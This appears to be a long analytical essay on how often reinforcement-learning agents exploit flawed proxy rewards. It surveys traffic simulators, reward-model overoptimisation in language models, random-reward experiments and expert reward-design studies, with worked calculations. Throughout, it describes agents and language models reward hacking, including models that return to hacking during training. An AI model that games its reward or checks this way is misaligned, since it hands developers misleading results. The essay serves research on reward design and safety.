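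A pass-or-fail score can make steady change look sudden, because it doesn't change until performance crosses the pass mark. Average commute time would show steady change as steady. If larger networks made the ramp car wait one minute, then two, then three, the average would worsen step by step. A sudden worsening in the average is therefore decent evidence of a sudden change in driving. But the size and even the direction of the jump depend on the measure. In the invented merge example, the switch to stopping would appear as a sudden improvement if the true reward were the median commute instead of the mean.

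The description of the driving on either side of the threshold is the best evidence for a real transition, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the curve. It supports the claim that agents use two distinct strategies in the merge task. Showing that they switch between them at a definite size, and that the other three cases work the same way, would require many training runs at closely spaced sizes around each threshold.

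### The same simulators with five runs each

*Correlated Proxies* reports five runs per setting, but it compares the agents with a base policy rather than with smaller networks. Its results therefore help show whether exploitation is repeatable, but not whether it begins suddenly as agents become more capable.

In traffic, the median true reward after training on the proxy was more than 15 standard deviations below that of the base policy. With five runs, no result can lie more than three standard deviations from the median, so every agent must have done worse than the base policy. The same holds for glucose, where the spread was even smaller relative to the gap. In the COVID task, the gap was about 2.5 standard deviations (a gap of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 6.86), so one of the five agents could have done at least as well as the base policy. Chance differences in starting point cannot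 explain the drop in true reward in traffic and glucose, at least with these proxies and this amount of training.

The experiments also vary how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour, which is close to varying its capability. They subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the agent's *occupancy measure* moves away from that of the base policy. The occupancy measure records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, with later steps counting for less. A car that waits on a ramp forever therefore incurs a large penalty.

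| Median true reward | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |

With the penalty, the same flawed proxies led to better results than the base policy in all three tasks. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who cannot measure true reward would have trouble picking. They still show that a proxy that is harmful under unlimited optimisation can be useful when optimisation is limited.

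The mathematics behind the penalty explains why. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy can then be split into r times the true reward plus a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. When the agent moves away from the base policy, the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to its proxy gain, where χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how different the two occupancy measures are. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward, which gives the bound

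**true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r**

If the correlation is 0.8 and an agent gains 0.4 on the proxy with a divergence of 0.25, the remainder accounts for at most 0.3, so true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If a stronger agent gains 1.0 at the same correlation but with a divergence of 4, the remainder could account for 1.2. The lower bound on the change in true reward is then −0.25, so a loss is possible but not certain. A more capable agent can therefore score higher on the same proxy and yet diverge so far that the correlation no longer guarantees a gain in true reward.

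### Larger language models and learned rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that performance changed smoothly with optimisation, and that the size of the policy, the language model being trained, had almost no effect on exploitation. The policies were trained against a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human comparisons which of two responses people prefer and so serves as a proxy for human judgment. Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised language models against those proxies and tracked the gold score.

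They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's responses have moved from those it gave at the start. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

**R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score first rises and then declines. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, and the score returns to its starting level at e<sup>α/β</sup>, about 2.7 times as far out. The formula contains no cliff.

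Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. They chose a similar formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Pan and colleagues had concluded from their sudden shifts that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch exploitation. The two findings are compatible, since Gao's concerns further optimisation of the same model and Pan's concerns larger networks, but Gao's shows that exploitation is sometimes quite predictable.

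Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters as policies. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy noticeably more. Gao and colleagues found this counterintuitive. They suggest that training may mostly reweight what the initial model can already do, so that extra size improves the starting point without adding optimisation pressure.

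This is evidence against the idea that larger agents always exploit more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Pan and colleagues varied size at least a hundredfold and trained their agents from scratch, so a small network might never have learned the behaviour that an exploit requires, whereas both language models could write fluent text before optimisation began. Gao and colleagues also caution that they may have missed trends with policy size, and that models able to manipulate their reward model deliberately could cause phase changes, after which the smooth curves would no longer hold.

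Later work mostly supports the smooth curves but doesn't settle the effect of model size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length, so by this measure the weaker policies were more prone to a crude shortcut.

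*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds log M, only more data helps, and it helps slowly because doubling log M requires squaring M, for example going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million. The formula fits well across reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but these are the sizes of the proxy, not of the policy that optimises it.

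A stronger model can also earn more of its reward by solving the task as intended. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied two small language models that went back to reward hacking after a period of solving problems legitimately. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never went back, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still did. The experimenters then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Greater capability can therefore help an agent find an exploit, but it can also make the exploit unnecessary if the task is easy enough for the agent to solve. On *SpecBench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, stronger models tended to have smaller reward-hacking gaps, though even the strongest still had one.

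## Studies that test many reward functions or many training runs

Researchers can test many cases by having a computer generate the rewards. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) drew pairs of rewards at random. They used one reward in each pair as the true reward and mixed in the other to make proxies. They then tracked the true reward as they optimised each proxy harder. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. People usually paraphrase Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

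### Random rewards in small worlds

The experiments use four types of environment, all small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly.

| Environment | Layout | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | A square grid with exits in two opposite corners | 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 |
| Cliff | A grid with a cliff along the bottom row, where any move beside the edge has a 50 percent chance of a fall | 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 |
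| RandomMDP | Abstract states with random odds of moving from one to another | 2 to 512 states |
| TreeMDP | A branching tree in which half of the end points finish the run and the other half lead back to the start | Depth 2 to 9 |

In most of them, each end point gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and every other location gets one between −1 and 0. A program then sets a random share of these values to zero. From each pair of rewards, it makes ten proxies of the form

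**R<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward**

with t ranging from 0 to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between a proxy and the true reward as an angle. They treat each reward function as a vector with one number for every combination of situation and action. A policy's total reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how often that combination occurs under the policy (the policy's occupancy measure). Some changes to a reward, such as adding the same amount everywhere, don't affect how it ranks policies. The researchers remove the parts of each vector that have no effect on ranking, then measure the angle between the vectors that remain. An angle of 0 degrees means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 90 degrees means they are unrelated.

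Two random vectors with many entries are usually almost perpendicular, so the ten blends cover a wide range of angles from the true reward. If the vectors are exactly perpendicular and equal in length, a blend with 10 percent of the other reward is about 6 degrees from the true reward, and an even blend is 45 degrees away.

The researchers varied optimisation pressure in two ways. One method adds a bonus to the proxy reward for acting randomly, then shrinks the bonus. The other calculates the value Q of each action and picks actions with probability proportional to e<sup>Q/α</sup>, so lowering α raises the pressure. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent picks it about 2.7 times as often when α is 1, but about 22,000 times as often when α is 0.1. With either method, the agent acts at random under zero pressure and follows the best policy for the proxy under full pressure. The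 program works out the values from the known rules of the environment, without a neural network or trial and error. If an exploit scores highest on the proxy, the agent will therefore find it at full pressure, whereas a weak agent might miss it.

A fall is any drop in true reward between its peak and its value at full optimization pressure. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 counts the same as a drop from 0.80 to 0.10. If optimizing a proxy steadily raises true reward to only 0.3, that does not count as a fall, even though the policy misses most of the possible true reward.

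Karwowski and colleagues report 30,400 data points, so 19.3 percent is about 5,900 falls. The settings they list give 30,800 combinations if each proxy is counted once for each method of varying pressure, which suggests that the rate is per proxy and method. Each pair of random rewards yields ten proxies, so there are at most about 3,000 independent pairs. Even if all ten proxies from a pair always gave the same result, the sampling error would be only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

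That small error applies to the mixture of settings the researchers chose, and a different mixture would give a different rate. Falls were more common when the angle between the rewards was larger and when there was more optimisation pressure. They were less severe for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards. If all ten proxies had been close to the true reward, the rate would have been lower.

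### Why the true reward turns around

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat sides and corners, usually in many dimensions. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this solid. To optimise it, the agent moves as far as possible in that direction, turning when it reaches a side.

With three actions and one situation, the solid is a flat triangle. Suppose a robot divides its day between sweeping, mopping and idling. The true reward for a full day is 1 for sweeping, 2 for mopping and 0 for idling. Proxy A gives 1.4 for sweeping and 1.6 for mopping, while proxy B gives 1.6 for sweeping and 1.4 for mopping. The robot starts by idling 60 percent of the time, then shifts its time in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest.

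| | A: sweep / mop / idle | A: true reward | B: sweep / mop / idle | B: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 / 20 / 60% | 0.60 | 20 / 20 / 60% | 0.60 |
| Idle time runs out | 44 / 56 / 0% | 1.56 | 56 / 44 / 0% | 1.44 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 0 / 100 / 0% | 2.00 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 1.00 |

At first, the robot replaces idling with both sweeping and mopping. This raises the true reward under either proxy, even though both proxies get the relative value of the jobs wrong. Once the idle time is gone, the robot can do more of one job only by doing less of the other. Proxy A ranks the jobs correctly, so the robot switches to mopping and the true reward keeps rising. Proxy B ranks them in reverse, so the robot switches to sweeping and the true reward falls.

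The angle between proxy and true reward is about 23 degrees for A and 37 degrees for B. At 30 degrees, the proxy values both jobs equally. A small change in the proxy around this point switches the final policy from one corner of the triangle to another and changes its true reward from 2 to 1. In larger environments, the agent runs into many sides, and each turn carries a risk that true reward will start to fall, so more optimization pressure makes a fall more likely.

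This account explains a sudden change of direction, but not necessarily a sudden loss of true reward. Under proxy B, true reward declines steadily as the robot replaces mopping with sweeping. The abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues found are steeper and would need a further explanation. For example, networks below a certain size may be unable to represent the exploit. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the steepest route, but their experiments did not test this with neural networks.

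The example also shows when to stop optimizing. Proxy reward rises by about 1.23 for each unit of distance the policy moves through the triangle until the idle time runs out, and by only 0.14 after that. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the largest possible angle θ can avoid any fall in true reward by stopping once the gain per unit drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector, with its irrelevant parts removed. That length is 1.23 for both proxies here, so if θ is 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.79 and optimization stops when the idle time runs out.

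Stopping there prevents a loss of 0.44 in true reward under proxy B but gives up the same amount under proxy A. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

### Hackable in principle

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may be random, nearly every pair of reward functions is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Almost all of the random proxies are therefore hackable, but true reward fell for fewer than a fifth of them.

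Proxy A and the true reward are a hackable pair because a change in policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A robot that mops for 80 percent of the day and idles for the rest earns 1.28 on proxy A and 1.6 on the true reward. If it sweeps all day instead, it earns 1.4 on the proxy but only 1 on the true reward. However, a robot that fully optimises proxy A mops all day, which is the best possible policy.

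The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, but the harm may then be tiny. Mopping for 99 percent of the day and idling for the rest earns 1.584 on proxy A and 1.98 on the true reward. Mopping for 95 percent and sweeping for 5 percent earns 1.59 on the proxy and 1.95 on the true reward. The rewards count as hackable because the second policy does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, even though the loss is only 0.03.

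Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about which policies training passes through, because training is unpredictable. Their theorem is therefore useful as a warning that no interesting proxy is safe under every possible change of policy. It can't be used to estimate how often proxies get exploited, because it assigns no probabilities to those changes and sets no minimum on the damage.

Restricting the available policies can make a proxy safe. If the robot must spend the whole day on one activity, proxy A and the true reward rank its three options identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial safe pair of proxy and true reward, though safety can depend on small details. In their room-cleaning example, a proxy that values all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy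 is hackable, because it favours cleaning the first two rooms over cleaning the last one alone, which is worth more.

Trained agents may also fail to exploit a known flaw. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a forum post, describes seven failed attempts to get a small language model to exploit flawed proxies in the word game Wordle. One attempt removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In the original set-up, exploiting the proxy gained only about 0.03 to 0.04 in reward, which may have been too little to influence training. The seven attempts were successive efforts to get the same result, so they don't give a useful rate of exploitation.

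### Counting exploited episodes

Researchers can also train many agents and inspect what they do. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments include Atari games, simulated robots and simple grids, plus three that the researchers built to provoke exploitation.

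Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found exploitation in 21.3 percent. The rate was 28.7 percent in Atari games and 16.2 percent in the robot simulations. The researchers used six automatic detectors for the other 13,091 episodes and counted an episode as exploitation if at least three flagged it. One detects drops in the correlation between proxy and true reward, for example, and another detects unusual sequences of actions. The rate across all 15,247 episodes was 23.7 percent. Shihab and colleagues warn that this figure is partly circular, because the detectors supply the labels.

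Both rates are per episode during training, so they depend on which part of training the episodes come from. Shihab and colleagues report that exploitation begins between episodes 200 and 800. But 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random starting points per combination would make 750 training runs, with only about 20 episodes each. Either the episodes are a small sample from much longer runs, or there were far fewer runs. The researchers don't explain how they chose the episodes, and choosing more from late in training could raise the rate without any change in the agents.

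The breakdown by environment is also odd. If every environment supplied the same number of labelled episodes, the three built to provoke exploitation would have an exploitation rate of at most about 21 percent, well below that of ordinary Atari games. Either the episodes were spread very unevenly across environments, or those three provoked less exploitation than the ordinary games did.

The choice of true reward matters here too. For the robot simulations, Shihab and colleagues give energy efficiency as an example of the true objective, so a robot that runs fast but wastes energy may count as exploiting its reward, although many people who use these simulations only want speed.

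A separate experiment with 600 training runs fits the geometric account better. Shihab and colleagues varied how closely the reward matched the true objective, how often the agent received it and how complicated it was. Close alignment had the largest effect, lowering the exploitation rate by about 31 percentage points. Frequent rewards lowered it by about 19 points, and complicated rewards raised it by about 9.

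### How detector error changes a rate

In the expert-labelled episodes, 78.4 percent of those the combined detector flagged contained exploitation (its *precision*), and it flagged 81.7 percent of all the episodes that contained exploitation (its *recall*).

In 1,000 episodes with a real rate of 21.3 percent, 213 contain exploitation and the detector catches 174 of them. Those 174 are 78.4 percent of all flags, so the detector flags 222 episodes, 48 of them false alarms. Its reported rate is therefore 22.2 percent, close to the real rate because the 39 missed cases offset most of the 48 false alarms.

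This balance breaks down at other rates. The 48 false alarms come from 787 clean episodes, a false-alarm rate f of 6.1 percent. If p is the real rate of exploitation, then

**share flagged = recall × p + f × (1 − p)**

and solving for p gives the correction

**p = (share flagged − f) / (recall − f)**

The table assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Real rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
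|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 41% |
| 21.3% | 22.2% | 78% |
| 50% | 43.9% | 93% |

A detector with a precision of 78 percent in one set of episodes can be wrong about most of the episodes it flags in another set where exploitation is rare. If the true rate of exploitation were 5 percent, the detector would give an estimate of nearly 10 percent.

The formula gives 23.3 percent when applied to the 23.7 percent for all episodes. This estimate is rough because the published precision and recall describe a weighted vote of the detectors, while the labels came from the three-of-six rule.

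The correction matters more for the simulated applications in the same work (a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot). Exploitation rates there were between 11.6 and 18.7 percent, and countermeasures reduced them to between 2.9 and 4.2 percent. The detector's precision and recall in these tests imply that it flags about 3 to 5 percent of clean episodes. If the reported rates came from the detector, all the exploitation that remained after the countermeasures could be false alarms.

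In January 2026, Shihab and colleagues replaced their paper with a revision called *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Its abstract mentions the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes but not the full 15,247, and gives no exploitation rate. The revision adds 1,200 labelled outputs from language models, on which detection has 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall.

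The revised abstract also describes a different detection method. The new method makes controlled changes to things like formatting or a flaw in the simulated physics and checks whether the score depends on them more than on the quality of the work, whereas the old one combined six detectors. Yet precision and recall on the original episodes are still 78.4 and 81.7 percent, and the largest reduction in exploitation is still 54.6 percent. Two different methods would be unlikely to match on all three figures, so the revision may mostly redescribe the old method, but the abstract doesn't explain the match.

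The 21.3 percent rate is the better of the two published, because it comes from human labels and needs no correction for detector error. It is still weak evidence of how often agents exploit rewards, because the choice of episodes is unexplained and the true objectives are open to dispute. The finding that closer alignment reduces exploitation is more credible, because Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern with a completely different method.

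### A clear denominator, but unrealistic rewards

When reward functions are generated randomly, nobody picks the individual flaws for looking exploitable, as can happen with hand-made proxies. Other researchers can also repeat the draw and check the exploitation rate. But designers reward things like speed or points rather than giving every square of a grid its own random value, so their mistakes affect whole classes of situations. For example, a reward that leaves out cars waiting on a ramp is wrong for every second they wait.

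Reward errors of the same size at each step can have very different effects on the total, depending on whether they cancel. Suppose an agent takes 25 steps and the reward for each is wrong by 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 5, the square root of 25. If they all go the same way, it is off by 25. This doesn't prove that designers' mistakes are easier to exploit than random errors, because an optimiser can search for routes on which random errors add up.

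Other differences would lower the rate. Designers usually start with some idea of what they want, so their rewards may be closer to the true one than most random blends. They also watch the agent and correct the reward when the agent misbehaves, a step missing from the experiments with random rewards. The 19.3 percent could therefore be too high or too low for rewards that people write, and testing another 30,000 random rewards would not show which.

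## What practitioners report and how often experts get a reward wrong

People who write rewards rarely estimate how often they go wrong, though they should have the best idea. Krakovna and colleagues call exploitation common without giving a rate, and OpenAI says only that imperfect proxies "sometimes" lead to unwanted or dangerous actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long introduction to the field, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue".

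"Daily" measures how many days have a case, not what share of rewards or training runs go wrong. A team that starts hundreds of runs a day could see a case every day even if very few of those runs went wrong.

### What "at least 70 percent" refers to

Irpan (2018) writes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that when people ask him whether reinforcement learning can solve their problem, he tells them it can't, and he thinks he is right at least 70 percent of the time. That figure covers the problems people bring to him, and a bad reward is only one of several reasons the method might fail. He also blames the enormous amount of practice that agents need, the strength of simpler methods and the role of luck in training. On a simple pendulum-balancing task, with a reward he considered well designed, three of his ten runs failed although they differed only in their random starting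 points.

Irpan calls reward hacking the exception and says that agents much more often settle on a mediocre behaviour because they explored too little. In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for speed learns to flip onto its back and move forward from there. Running upright would have earned more, so the reward was not at fault. In an example of reward hacking, a friend wanted a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table in place, so the arm earned its reward by knocking the table over, which made the point land next to the arm.

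Because both robots look equally broken on video, someone who counts strange results without checking which behaviour earns more reward will overestimate how often rewards are to blame. Irpan's comparison is biased towards underestimating this, because he reserves "reward hacking" for clever, unexpected solutions. A car that brakes a little too rarely because of a badly chosen weight would hardly count. The comparison is also one researcher's impression from 2018, and he notes that his stories about faulty rewards are secondhand.

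Engineering records would be more reliable than impressions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains "organisations" of AI agents, merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during its training run, or about 2.7 per repository, even though it had audited the environments beforehand. But the fixes cover tasks with missing parts as well as tasks that leaked their answers, and the number of fixes doesn't show what share of environments had a faulty reward.

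A brief search found no practitioner who has published what share of their own rewards turned out to have bugs, and no survey on the question, though it could have missed either. The workshop abstract *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* describes measuring how common misalignment is in rewards that people design, but gives no figure.

### What surveys have asked instead

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) came closest to the missing survey in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*. They went through 761 forum posts and bug reports, identified 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning and sorted them into 11 types. They then emailed 210 programmers and researchers to ask whether they had encountered each type, and 19 replied. The most familiar types concerned exploration, and 89 percent of respondents had seen a program in which the agent never tried anything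 new.

None of the 11 fault types concerned the design of the reward. When Nikanjam and colleagues asked what was missing, three of the 19 respondents mentioned problem definition, including the reward function. The researchers excluded these answers because the study covered faults in programs, and a program can run correctly while rewarding the wrong behavior.

Even if the list had included bad rewards, asking people whether they had ever met a fault would be a poor way to measure how common faults are. If 5 percent of rewards had a bug, 79 percent of people who had written 30 rewards would have met at least one. If the rate were four times as high, at 20 percent, nearly all of them would have.

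For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 22 of them (92 percent) reported designing it by trial and error. Asking about the most recent reward gives a clear denominator of one reward per person and keeps people from picking their most memorable failure. The results still depend on people remembering how they worked and describing it honestly.

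However, using trial and error doesn't mean the reward was flawed. A designer who corrects a reward after seeing a robot exploit it is using trial and error, and so is one who adjusts a sound reward to speed up training. The 92 percent shows that designers usually revise their rewards after watching an agent, so many first versions probably disappoint them in some way. The figure doesn't measure how many of those versions an agent exploited, or how many flaws survived the revisions.

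### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by examining published rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. These included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details.

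They applied eight sanity checks. Failing one of the first five indicates a problem with the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no assurance that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers used hints, and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied closely offered an assurance |
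| 2. Order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving over staying parked even at a crash rate worse than a drunk teenager's | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
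| 6. Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

The denominators differ because the checks need different information. For example, Knox and colleagues couldn't calculate the total reward for a crash from one of the ten papers, so the second and third checks cover only nine. They also describe the fifth check as highly subjective, because there is no agreed list of everything a driving reward should include.

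The second check is simply to add up the points for different outcomes. In Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 point in a crash, for a total of 3. A parked car earns 0, so the reward favours driving and crashing over staying parked. One of the published rewards that Knox quotes gives up to 1 point per step for driving at 80 km/h and deducts 10 for a collision. Under that reward, a car that drives at 80 km/h for 11 steps and then crashes earns more than a car that stays parked.

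The third check asks how much risk the reward accepts. Suppose that a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an average of 4, so the reward favours it over staying parked. The two options are equally good when the chance p of success satisfies

**10p − 50(1 − p) = 0**

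which gives p = 5/6, or one crash for every five successful trips. Counting the crashed trip as half a journey and taking each trip to be 10 km, the reward accepts a crash every 55 km.

Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with American crash statistics. Under the most cautious reward, a policy was still acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does.

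One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is irrelevant. Of the other eight, six fail the second check and all fail the third.

Designers could have a good reason to keep the collision penalty small. If an untrained agent loses a huge amount of reward for every collision, it may learn that staying still is safest and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they suggest starting with a better policy, or temporarily reducing the penalty and raising it as the agent learns, so that the final reward still matches what people want.

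A reward that favours crashing over staying parked doesn't necessarily produce cars that crash. If completing the trip earns more than either, an agent that can drive well should complete the trip. The flaw matters most when the agent can't yet drive safely, or when driving faster earns enough extra reward to make up for more crashes. Seven of the nine rewards therefore had a serious flaw, but the number of trained agents that exploited it could be much smaller.

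The fourth check, on what trained agents did, supports this distinction. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature. They did see a subtle one, in which a car kept to the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, even when a racing driver would cut the corner. They suspect that designers had found the worst loopholes by trial and error and removed them before publication.

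Publication skews the other results too, though in a less obvious direction. Researchers publish rewards that worked well enough for their experiment, so earlier drafts were probably worse. On the other hand, a reward for a research prototype in a simulator doesn't need as much care as one for cars on public roads. The review is good evidence that published driving rewards around that time had basic flaws, but we can't assume these figures hold for first drafts or commercial systems.

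### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards from scratch and tested every final version, so no failure was missed because someone forgot it or left it unpublished. Three of the researchers, Knox, Allievi and Stone, had also worked on the driving review, so the two projects share a way of thinking about rewards, although their data are separate.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, so they had solid training but not necessarily years of practice.

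They worked on a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

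Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, including the *discount factor*, which determines how much the agent values later rewards. Each session lasted an hour and paid $40, with another $10 for the ten best agents. Participants had to train at least three agents, then submit their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings.

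Every participant could have used a perfect reward, which gave 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 percent of participants added intermediate rewards, such as one for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues tested each submission with *value iteration*, which calculates the best policy directly from the rules of the game. They calculated one policy for the participant's reward and discount factor and another for the perfect reward, then ran each policy for 100 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. The reward was *valid* for a layout if the participant's policy did as well as the other. A reward that was valid for all 12 possible layouts *encoded the task*.

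| | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | 10 | 15 | 25 (83%) |
| Valid with food and water in opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 14 (47%) |
| Failed to encode the task | 8 (67%) | 8 (44%) | 16 (53%) |

The 53 percent failure rate combines results from two grid sizes. Booth and colleagues started with the larger grid and switched to the smaller one after they saw participants struggle. The longest route between food and water is 16 steps in the larger grid and 9 in the smaller one, so the higher failure rate in the larger grid makes sense, although the groups are too small to be sure of the difference. With 30 participants in all, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the overall failure rate is 36 to 70 percent.

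Some participants could have missed the problem during trial and error because the game placed food and water at random each time they trained a new agent. If all 12 layouts are equally likely, food and water land in opposite corners one time in three, and someone who trained only three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing that happen. A reward could therefore look fine in every test its designer ran and still fail in a layout the designer knew was possible.

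The validity test assumes an agent that optimises the reward almost perfectly. It therefore shows whether a reward has an exploitable flaw, but not whether an agent in training would find the exploit. The test also counts any loss as a failure, so a reward that makes the agent miss a few meals fails along with one that keeps it from ever eating.

### Why one participant's agent would never eat

The participant whom Booth and colleagues call P23 submitted a reward that is valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones.

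| P23's reward per step | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With food and water in opposite corners, the agent maximises this reward by waiting at the water and drinking, which keeps it hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.5 per step for as long as the episode lasts. This happens even though the reward's ranking seems sensible, with the agent earning most when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and least when it is both.

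The following calculation is the author's own, based on the rules of the game. Suppose the agent instead leaves the water for food that is 9 steps away. If it gets thirsty on the way, it turns back at once, because it can't eat while thirsty. If it reaches the food first, it eats until it gets thirsty, then walks back and drinks.

A trip that reaches the food takes 29 steps on average:

- The walk there takes 9 steps at 0.5, for a total of 4.5.
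- The agent eats for an average of 10 steps. Nine earn 1.0, and the last earns 0.5 because thirst strikes during it, for a total of 9.5.
- The walk back takes 9 steps at −0.05, for a total of −0.45.
- The drink takes one step and earns 0.5.

The total is 14.05, or 0.48 per step, which is slightly less than the agent would earn by waiting at the water. The agent has only a 39 percent chance (0.9<sup>9</sup>) of getting through nine steps without becoming thirsty. It earns even less on the other trips, since it walks back thirsty without having eaten.

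| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst strikes | 73% | 39% |
| Reward per step on trips that reach the food | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| **Reward per step over all trips** | **0.62** | **0.39** |
| **Reward per step for staying at the water** | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| Steps without hunger in 200, travelling | About 106 | About 45 |
| Steps without hunger in 200, staying | 0 | 0 |

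When food is 3 steps away, the agent earns more under P23's reward by travelling to it, which also satisfies its hunger. When food is 9 steps away, the agent earns more by staying where it is, and it never eats.

The general formula shows where the preference changes. If the food is D steps away and s = 0.9<sup>D</sup> is the chance of reaching it in time, then

**average reward per step = (4.45 + 5.55s) / (21 − 10s)**

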